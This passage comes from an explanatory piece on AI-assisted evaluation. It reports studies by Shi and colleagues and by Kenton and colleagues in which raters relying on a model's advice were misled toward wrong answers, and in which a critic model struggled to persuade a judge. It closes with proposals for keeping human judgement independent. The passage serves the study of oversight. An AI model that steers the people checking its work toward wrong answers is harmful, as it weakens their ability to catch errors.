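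These are comparisons between groups, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused the whole difference. On two of the eight datasets, the models being scored could also search the web, while the assistants could not. Still, simple deference to Sonnet cannot explain all of the raters' errors. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. They could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, and with at most three to choose from, picking at random would have done better. Something in the wrong answer, or in the reason given for it, seems to have led both the raters and Sonnet to prefer it.

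An assistant can also identify the right answer but fail to convince the rater of it. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones accurately when they trained it with the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

One alternative is to keep people's judgements separate from the model's and choose between them afterwards. In Shi and colleagues' data, choosing perfectly between Sonnet's judgements and those of unaided raters would have given 78% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The methods they tried, which relied mainly on how confident each source was, were slightly less accurate on average than the better of the two sources.

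Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any advice, or giving them evidence without the model's verdict. An earlier study of fact-checking found that raters relied on a model more appropriately when they saw only the evidence. Shi and colleagues recommend testing both ideas on answers about which the model is confident and wrong, since a system that consults people only when the model is unsure would never show them those answers.
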